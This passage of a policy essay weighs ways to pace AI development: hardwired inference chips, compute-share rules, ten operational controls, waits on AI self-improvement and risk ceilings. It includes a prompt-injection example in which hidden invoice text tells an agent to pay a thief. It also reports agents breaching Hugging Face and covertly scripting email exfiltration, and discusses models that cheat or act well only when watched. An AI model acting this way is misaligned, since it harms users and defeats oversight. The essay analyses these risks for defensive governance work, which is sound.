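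An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed to learn from errors and change the weights. But training and inference share much of the same arithmetic, so it is hard to make a flexible chip that is good at inference but useless for training. A simpler method is to build a finished model into the chip, with no adjustable weights to train.

At least one company, the Toronto startup Taalas, already makes such a chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes its HC1, which has a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters permanently encoded in its transistors. Taalas reports that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and that the card draws about 200 watts. An ordinary chip spends most of its energy moving weights in and out of memory, which the HC1 doesn't need to do. The model is small by frontier standards, though. One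 with 400 billion parameters, 50 times as many, would probably need many chips.

Chips with a model built into the silicon have had a limited market because companies replace their best models so often. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would remove this problem, since the built-in model would stay current for years. Existing AI chips would have to remain in service at first. Countries would register them and check that nobody was using them for training, then phase them out as production of inference-only chips increased. Scientists could keep some in internationally supervised "preserves" for declared research done in the open.

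The gradual retirement of old chips is the main advantage over a simple cap, because it would address Forethought's worry about chips piling up during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies a related danger while the agreement is still in force. As each side's compute grows, a country that secretly resumes development can reach the old frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Under the hardwired pause, compute would grow only through chips that can't train models, and the supply of chips that can would stop growing and then shrink.

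Both the United States and China would have to take part for the full ten years. Fithian and Holliday assume only that each country would want to pause if it could check that the other was pausing, not that the two trust each other. The United States could pause alone for a while, which might make China more interested in pausing too. Control would again begin with the supply chain. ASML's most advanced lithography machines depend on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, and a handful of governments acting together could cut off the supply of new chips. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese project to overtake the frontier would need an improbably large share of the country's chips.

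Countries would need a good count of existing chips before they could rely on the pause, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely. Mint also warns that the companies whose models were approved before the pause could become monopolists, because no newcomer could train a rival. The plan would also be difficult to combine with the MIRI treaty as written. That treaty restricts research on more efficient AI chips, including inference chips, so the technical body would have to permit the designs that the hardwired pause depends on.

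Existing models would keep working and would probably become faster and cheaper to use. Holliday suggests that the new chips could run only models that have met a safety standard. This restriction would be a physical version of the approved-model check that Barnett thinks governments would need if a dangerous model already existed. It would also stop a model from training its successor on those chips, but the model could still do other AI research, such as devising a more efficient training method for somebody who still had the old chips. The article in Mint accepts that how long the pause could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

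Faults in a model could become harder to repair. A company can normally change a model's weights and load the new version onto the same chips, but the weights in an HC1 cannot change. The chip has a small amount of memory for adapters, which are sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, and these might be enough for minor corrections. If the model turned out to have a serious flaw, the operator might have to replace the hardware or switch it off. A chip that can load any approved model would avoid this problem, but its designers would have to find another way to prevent training.

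### Reserving compute for customers

A government could also slow AI development by telling companies how to use the chips they already have. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for doing this within the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group believes the government could require companies to slow down today with very little preparation. Another of its ideas is a compute-allocation minimum, which would require a company to devote at least a set share of its compute to outside customers or to safety research that it publishes.

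Suppose a law required companies to spend 70 percent of their compute on inference for outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. Only 5 percent would remain for everything else, including training new models, running experiments and using AI systems to do AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research and development in 2025. If nearly all of that went towards making models more capable, the law would cut the share of compute used for this purpose to about a tenth of its 2025 level.

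The effect on the largest training runs could be much smaller. Final training runs probably took about 5 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which is the share the law would leave. The company could still do a run of the usual size if it gave up nearly all its experiments, but it would have to commit to that expensive run knowing much less about what would work. Unlike a compute cap, the rule would therefore slow the search for better methods more than it would limit the size of any particular model.

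A fixed share would also delay progress only once. If compute kept doubling about every six months, losing nine-tenths of its research compute would set a company back by about 20 months. After that, the 5 percent would grow as fast as the company's total stock of chips, and progress could resume at roughly its old speed. To keep slowing progress, the government would have to raise the required shares or limit the total stock. This estimate is rough because it ignores better algorithms and assumes that progress depends on research compute in the same way as it depends on the size of training runs.

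ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses similar reasoning to judge what the United States would lose by acting alone. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses proportionally less ground. Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute or on automated AI research to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

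A company could obey such a law and still do more research than the law was meant to allow. It could sell inference to a friendly outside firm that did AI research and shared the results. It could train its models on its customers' conversations, so that compute used to serve customers also helped build the next model. If the limits were based on the number of chips rather than FLOP, the company could use its oldest chips to serve customers and keep the fastest for its researchers. Counting FLOP would prevent that, but auditors would have to inspect detailed records of what each chip had done.

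Safety research would be even harder to define. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a company would have a strong incentive to label such work as safety research. Requiring companies to publish this work would let outsiders judge whether the label was fair, but it would also give any useful technique to competitors, including those in countries without the rule.

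A minimum share for customers would mainly expand the use of existing models, because companies would have far more compute to run them. To use 70 percent of its compute on customers, a company might have to cut prices or give its service away. Customers would benefit, and more capable models would arrive more slowly. But many more copies of current models would be at work in offices, hospitals and banks, and the company's filters and monitors would have more requests to check. A developer that already struggled to supervise its systems would have more to supervise, and the law would not require it to supervise them any better.

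## The case for stricter maintenance and deployment discipline

A chip's calculations can hurt people only after someone connects the results to something that matters, such as a bank account, a laboratory or a user who wants instructions. Supporters of stricter operation therefore argue that rules should apply to those connections and to the people who make and supervise them.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model. In one, it summarises journal articles on a computer with no network connection, and a doctor reads the summaries. In the other, it can change drug doses in patients' records overnight while nobody is watching, and only this arrangement could kill a patient before anyone noticed. A compute threshold or cap would apply equally to both hospitals, because the two copies have identical weights and therefore the same training compute.

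### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic measures. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but loss of control would also require capable systems to gain power and people to then lose control of the powerful ones. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from gaining power, by controlling what they can reach and do.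 A compute cap would intervene earlier than either approach, by limiting capability itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model harmless, because harm often depends on facts the model lacks. An attacker who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise that person's public posts and then write them a friendly email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The model can't tell the two apart from the requests alone, so if it refused the attacker it would also refuse honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. They would screen purchases of the materials needed for biological weapons.

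Organisations also tend to extend trust gradually. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory. Careful organisations work this way, but a company in a hurry can skip the early stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions mainly because they rely on a single barrier. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the frontier. One invention that made training cheaper could defeat the policy and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example,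 anyone has for years been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders ran these programs on their own systems, which they could examine more deeply than outsiders, and the programs became standard security tools.

The estimate of a few months assumes that some companies keep advancing the frontier while others copy them. Under a worldwide halt like the one in the MIRI treaty, companies would have no new frontier models to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against such a halt would have to rest on their other argument, that enforcing it would take unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh measures as training became cheaper.

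Regulators who focus on model size can also overlook the systems people already use. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that no model then in use met the compute threshold in the American executive order on AI. The order focused more on what larger models might do in future than on auditing the harm that existing ones could cause. Hooker also argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. The largest models have since passed the order's threshold, but regulators still can't tell from a model's size what people have connected it to.

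*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI. It treats people, software and institutions as a single structure of controls, and traces safety problems to places where control breaks down. An alarm that nobody has the authority to act on would be a fault of this kind, even if the alarm itself works. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post in the same tradition, describes loss of control as a process that unfolds over time. If that is right, operators may have several chances to intervene.

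Amodei (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the choices of those who build and govern AI decide how large the risk is. He disagrees with people who imagined AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

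Careful training matters as much as careful deployment in this account. Amodei accepts only part of the case for operational discipline, because he still wants the slowdown he called for in September. His five principles for legislation include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Careful operation can itself slow development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a post in which he says Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

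### Whether anyone wants discipline instead of limits

None of these authors argues that careful operation should replace every limit on compute. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest. In 2025 they rejected policies that keep AI in a few hands, such as export controls on hardware. By May 2026 they called American chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people could disagree, and accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Hooker objects to compute thresholds as governments had designed them by 2024, and to relying on them too much. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* about policies that treat the use of AI in AI research as an illness. He still supports laws to keep humans in control of that research.

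Narayanan and Kapoor have also revised their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, so there was less need to worry about the speed of development. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but they maintain that known controls would have prevented the break-in. Harm can still depend on use, but "use" has to include tests and a company's own work, and controls have to begin long before release.

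### Ten controls in order

Narayanan and Kapoor list many suitable controls, several of them from older branches of engineering, but they do not discuss repair deadlines or retirement, both of which a full discipline would need.

Stricter discipline would begin with a risk assessment before anyone in the company uses a new model. Someone would write down what the model can do, what staff will connect it to and the worst that could happen as a result. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei wants the law to require an assessment before training or internal deployment, and wants developers to share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators.

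The operator gives the agent only the access it needs to do its job. If the agent makes a mistake or a stranger tricks it, the damage can't spread to files and tools the agent didn't need. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) calls an agent's freedom to choose how it carries out a task "delegated discretion". Singh dislikes talk of agents "going rogue" because the phrase obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions it set.

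A capable agent may find a way around its permissions, so the operator also isolates it. This should keep a model that misbehaves in a test from affecting anyone outside. Isolation can fail too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* acknowledges that models running with reduced safeguards got past their isolation in July 2026.

Live monitoring is needed in case isolation fails. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, accepts that a company may have to remove a model's safety filters to measure its full abilities, but sees no reason to stop monitoring it too. Someone must also be on call with the authority to stop the system, or a problem can continue for days after the first alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident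 Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) recommends making clear who has to respond. A person who had to approve every action would soon approve them all without looking, so software should handle routine cases and alert a human to unusual ones. An automatic circuit breaker can stop the system when events move too fast for anyone to react.

Staged release keeps a fault that testers missed from reaching everyone at once. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed which patients had sepsis in old records but didn't help with a new patient. A trial on a few wards might have exposed the mistake before other hospitals relied on the tool.

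An approval can also go out of date. Repeating the tests after each update prevents a company from relying on results for a version it no longer runs. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says a long task can also create new risks as it proceeds. He thinks each change should prompt a fresh look at the agent's abilities, its tools and whether it should continue.

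Repair deadlines prevent teams from repeatedly putting off known faults for work that seems more urgent. A company might allow one day to fix a fault that exposes customers' money and a month for one that produces badly formatted reports. If the company misses the deadline, the system loses the affected access until someone fixes the fault.

Rollback takes a bad update out of service while engineers search for the cause. Staff need to practise it, since an old version may no longer work with newer databases. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the bad one has already done, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend designing systems whose actions people can reverse.

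Incident reports help companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a new system for disclosing incidents and reported six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

The last step is to retire the agent. An agent that nobody uses may still hold valid passwords after everyone who understood it has left, and an intruder could use it as a way in. Operators retire an agent by cancelling its access, shutting down the copies they control and recording who did so. It helps to decide in advance what would force an early retirement.

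### An agent with access to email and payments

Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* describes how an assistant can gain power through a series of small conveniences. At first it only reads a calendar and suggests meeting times. Later its owner lets it reschedule appointments, send emails, book travel and use payment details. Each permission makes the assistant more useful but also lets its mistakes do more harm.

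A wholesaler might use an AI agent to handle suppliers' invoices, and let it read and send all the company's email and make payments from an account holding $3 million. An invoice could then arrive with a line of hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the wholesaler must pay a very large balance immediately. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. If the agent obeys, a thief could empty the account within hours.

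Suppose the company applies the ten controls to the same model. The company's risk assessment identifies two worst cases, an empty account and leaked email. The agent therefore gets access only to the invoices mailbox. It can pay only suppliers that a person has approved, up to a total of $10,000 a day, and only a person can change a supplier's bank details. It runs on a computer that can reach only the mail server and the payment service. A separate program compares each payment with the original order and phones a duty manager if the two don't match.

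For the first month, the agent drafts payments and a clerk sends them. It then makes small payments by itself, and reaches the full limit after three months. Whenever the developer updates the model, the company tests it on 500 old invoices, 50 of them doctored. If a doctored invoice gets through, the company restores the previous version if that version passes the same test. If it fails, the agent goes back to drafting, and the engineers have three days to fix the fault before the company takes the agent out of service. The bank holds every payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. The company reports attempted frauds to the bank and the developer, and when it replaces the agent, it cancels the old agent's passwords the same day.

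Suppose a thief finds a way past the rule on bank details anyway. The most the company can lose is roughly:

greatest loss ≈ daily limit × days until someone notices

If nobody notices for five days, the company loses up to $50,000 instead of $3 million. If the duty manager spots the fraud during the 24-hour hold, the company loses nothing. If the monitoring fails completely, the daily limit still helps, though the losses grow every day.

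Email needs similar limits. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). OpenAI was not sure why. If the wholesaler's mail server sent email only to approved addresses, it would block such copies even if the company didn't know why the agent had written the script.

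The potential loss is larger when many companies use the same model. If 10,000 firms had the same limits and one trick worked on all of them, thieves could take $100 million a day. This danger is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition among AI models. A wholesaler assessing only its own system would not find the risk, so the developer or a regulator would have to look for it.

### Can operators tell when a model is unsafe?

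In a December 2026 reply, Mowshowitz describes Amodei's position as a belief that "operational excellence", combined with moderate caution, can reduce AI risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's argument depends on the company being able to do so, but sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can, or how it would find out if it couldn't.

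It may be hard to find out whether a model is dangerous. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback, thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports OpenAI's view that it is becoming harder to determine exactly how capable a model is. Tests, alarms and staged releases all rely on some visible sign of trouble. A model that behaved well whenever someone might be watching could pass every stage and receive more access each time.

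Some controls, however, work without a diagnosis, as the wholesaler's daily limit does by applying equally to reliable and deceptive agents. Kapoor and Narayanan expect extra money to achieve more if companies spend it on such controls than on alignment. They also argued in 2025 that developers have advantages over a deceptive model, because they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They take some comfort from the incidents of 2026, in which agents were bad at hiding their tracks and came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear on any list of incidents.

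Limits on access also work only if the model can't break them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and that controls will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in them. Their reply is convincing for an agent that pays invoices, but much less so for a model that is better at finding security flaws than the engineers who built its controls. Mowshowitz would not build a superintelligent model at all, and argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that gradually improving alignment and monitoring while hoping for the best is not a plan.

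Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much AI research as possible to AI systems, which would leave people mainly reading the results. A company that did this would weaken human oversight of its most sensitive work just as its models became harder to judge.

### Operators who do not take care

One company's precautions cannot make another company's AI safe. In July 2026, KQED reported the Future of Life Institute's warning that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. A criminal running an open-weight model also has no reason to adopt any of these controls.

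Amodei hopes competition can help, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

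Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough. According to Hot Air's summary, his proposed law would require government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models, and would let the government block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also thinks voluntary safety frameworks may eventually have to become compulsory standards. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators in other industries have ended races to cut corners by making companies bear the cost. They now regard standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

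Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and testing but doubts that they would constrain developers much. The major developers already test their models before release. A company could satisfy a rule on risk reports without being candid, and he says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for a Californian law while keeping a separate policy. Compute limits are easier to verify, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre but needs judgement to decide whether a risk report is honest or whether the person on call would really shut down a profitable system.

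Such a law would do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a model. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to deal with that threat. A supplier of synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used to design it, and a hospital that has fixed its software flaws is harder to attack whether or not the attacker's model has safeguards. Resilience requires work from thousands of organisations, many of which have few security staff. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called the American government's efforts so far underwhelming. By September they thought AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, which would leave those organisations little time to prepare.

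## Proposals that use both

Several recent proposals combine a compute limit with operational controls because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A compute limit can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one of the same size. Testing sometimes can, but it takes time, and a company in a race has reason to rush it. The proposals differ mainly in how they use the limit. They may use it to select models for testing, to delay the next model while people study the current one, or to restrict the danger itself, or they may keep it in reserve until the danger looks real.

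### Compute as a filter

A regulator with a few dozen specialists can't examine every model that anyone trains, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), whose paper shares the title *Training Compute Thresholds* with the later European study, would use compute for this and for very little else. They say compute is only loosely linked to harm. It predicts how well a model predicts text, which is a rough guide to what the model can do. What the model can do is an even rougher guide to the harm it might cause, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can cope with an attack.

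They conclude that the cruder a measure is, the milder the duties attached to it should be. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the safeguards it needs should then depend on the test results. Regulators could require a few precautions from the start, such as strong protection for the weights, but the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. Most AI rules would not depend on compute, because harms such as unfair hiring decisions can come from software of any size.

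Regulators can begin with compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while the tests require a model that already exists. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

The European Union's AI Act mostly follows this pattern. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both measures could therefore cover some small, dangerous models.

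A filter also needs regular adjustment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit models above 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Only Congress could approve a new definition. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match one of today's 10^26 models with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Congress would have to update the definition quickly to keep up.

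Anthropic (2026) proposes a yearly review by a government agency. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test exempts universities and small companies, including any small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below the compute threshold regardless of its developer's finances. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

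Compute and money determine which developers are covered, but the duties themselves are operational. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish any disagreements with it. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

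Anthropic suggests that a government agency could fine the developer of an unsafe model, forbid new releases until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. An optional safeguard against political abuse would stop the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk. The agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required report, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk. The agency would therefore have no grounds to act if a competent evaluator missed the danger.

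In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this approach to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, and may then need stricter rules, some of which he was asking for by November.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's newer proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which developers use AI to build AI. If each new model is better at this work, the next one arrives sooner, and Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* describes how the gains could then grow with each version.

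The early part of the loop already seems to be running. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Each cycle leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on its successor.

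Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic's version lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work.

An invented example shows what such a wait could do. Suppose each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed and makes research 50 percent faster than the previous model did. During the wait, the company continues its research with its older models. The table gives the day it finishes each new model with no wait, a 90-day wait, and the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

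| New model | No wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 200 | 230 | 240 |
| Third | 253 | 310 | 360 |
| Fourth | 289 | 367 | 450 |
| Fifth | 313 | 413 | 523 |
| Sixth | 328 | 449 | 577 |

With no wait, the gap between models shrinks from 120 days to 16 by the sixth model. With a 90-day wait, it shrinks to 36 days, so the loop still speeds up, but less sharply. The company also finishes its third model ten days before it is allowed to use the second. By the time it finishes the sixth, testers have three new models to study at once. A fixed wait gives testers less time per model as the loop speeds up, which is a good reason to let an agency extend the wait.

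The loop may never accelerate like this. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the arguments of several sceptics, including Ramez Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that AI research has diminishing returns, with each advance taking more work than the last. In the example, if each model also took 50 percent more work than the one before, the extra work would cancel out the speedup and a new model would arrive every 120 days. A 90-day wait would stretch the gap to 150 days, so the rule would slow progress even if the sceptics were right.

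NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve their monitoring, isolation, testing, alignment work and understanding of what happens inside models. The Greek trade site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under his fifth principle, the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Without that power, a company could wait the 90 days and then deploy a worrying model anyway.

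Amodei would also restrict compute, but in China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him calling for domestic rules together with a block on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China and on remote access to data centres from there. A wait of up to three months for each major model would use up some of the American lead, which the chip controls are meant to preserve.

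The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is a stricter version of the same idea. Companies could use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay any chance for a deceptive new model to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders would have more warning of what those models can do. The group expects the rule to allow faster progress than fixed compute shares would while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger.

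Enforcing either wait requires someone to decide what counts as AI research. A model that designs a new training method is clearly doing AI research, but one that tidies up an engineer's code might only be helping with office software. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference with practice. It would prefer to exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies used them as a loophole.

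### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's first choice is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would lead to catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep the result below a ceiling.

The group illustrates this with openly speculative numbers. Suppose that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating the top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Suppose also that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. If each month's risk is independent, the total over 18 months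 is:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 percent

Over 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. Companies that took longer could therefore obey the ceiling and still run a greater total risk, unless the government lowered it as the slowdown went on.

The group calls its 1 percent ceiling on risk enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1 percent is a guess at what the United States could achieve alone, and the group would raise it if China sped up. A ceiling chosen this way could permit risks that almost nobody would accept given the choice.

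The group still ranks the ceiling above fixed compute shares. A fixed share provides most of its extra time while models are fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with alignment research. The ceiling also rewards companies for choosing safer methods. A company might accept an algorithm that needs ten times as much compute if people could follow its reasoning, because the lower risk would let the company continue without exceeding the ceiling. If staff caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the company would have a strong reason to withdraw that model at once. Under a fixed share, it could keep using the model as long as it stayed within its share.

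Fixed shares are harder to manipulate than risk estimates, as the AI Futures Project admits. Whether a company spent 70 percent of its compute on customers is a matter of fact, and the same share applies to all its rivals, while a risk estimate is a judgement. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. A risk ceiling would also require competent assessors who can estimate risk numerically. METR already assesses the leading companies, but the report that the AI Futures Project cites gives no numerical estimate.

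The group therefore suggests starting with simpler rules and moving towards the ceiling as assessors improve. It warns that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to cheat. A government could reduce this danger by keeping a fixed share under the ceiling, but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes the ceiling attractive.

### Prepare now, limit later

In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the automation of AI research does not yet justify a slowdown, but that the government should work out in advance what would. Officials would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a danger threshold. If a company crossed it, officials would encourage the company to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.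 Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

Until then, the institute recommends steps that would be useful even if the danger never came. One is to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, so that officials can judge the companies' claims for themselves. Another is to build a data centre where inspectors could verify what the chips are doing, which would also help enforce a compute treaty.

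Fist and Khan, two of the institute's researchers, think explicit thresholds could help people with very different forecasts agree. Someone who expects AI research to hit diminishing returns gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if those diminishing returns don't appear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they say their version would be impossible to carry out without preparation.

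The plan depends on setting the threshold before a company reaches it. In November, according to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. The government may have had much less time to prepare than new budgets and test data centres would require.

A reader of Fist and Khan's article raised another problem. The institute wants to extend the American lead over China, which seems to require more of the progress it may later need to restrain. Most of its measures avoid this problem because they would slow China, through chip controls and better protection against theft. But it also wants the United States to build more power plants and data centres. With more data centres, the government would have more chips to keep out of AI research if it later restricted that research.

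### Whether the combination is stronger

Two safeguards can be weaker together than one of them alone. Suppose that a compute threshold picks out nine in ten dangerous models, and that testers recognise the danger in eight out of ten models they examine. If they examine only models above the threshold, they catch:

0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent

Evaluators would catch 80 percent of dangerous models if they could afford to test every model. Using compute to choose which models to test saves money, but it can leave a dangerous small model untested. Anthropic's framework therefore has the weaknesses of both approaches, because it can overlook a small model and misjudge a large one. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models reduces the risk of overlooking one, but not the risk of misjudging a large model.

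Now suppose that a cap prevents nine in ten dangerous models from being built, and that testers examine every model below it. A dangerous model gets through only if both safeguards fail:

0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent

The MIRI treaty has this structure, since it bans the largest training runs and requires approval for medium-sized ones. The real figure would probably be worse than 2 percent. A new training method that gave a small model dangerous abilities would defeat the cap, and could also surprise testers who expected small models to be weak.

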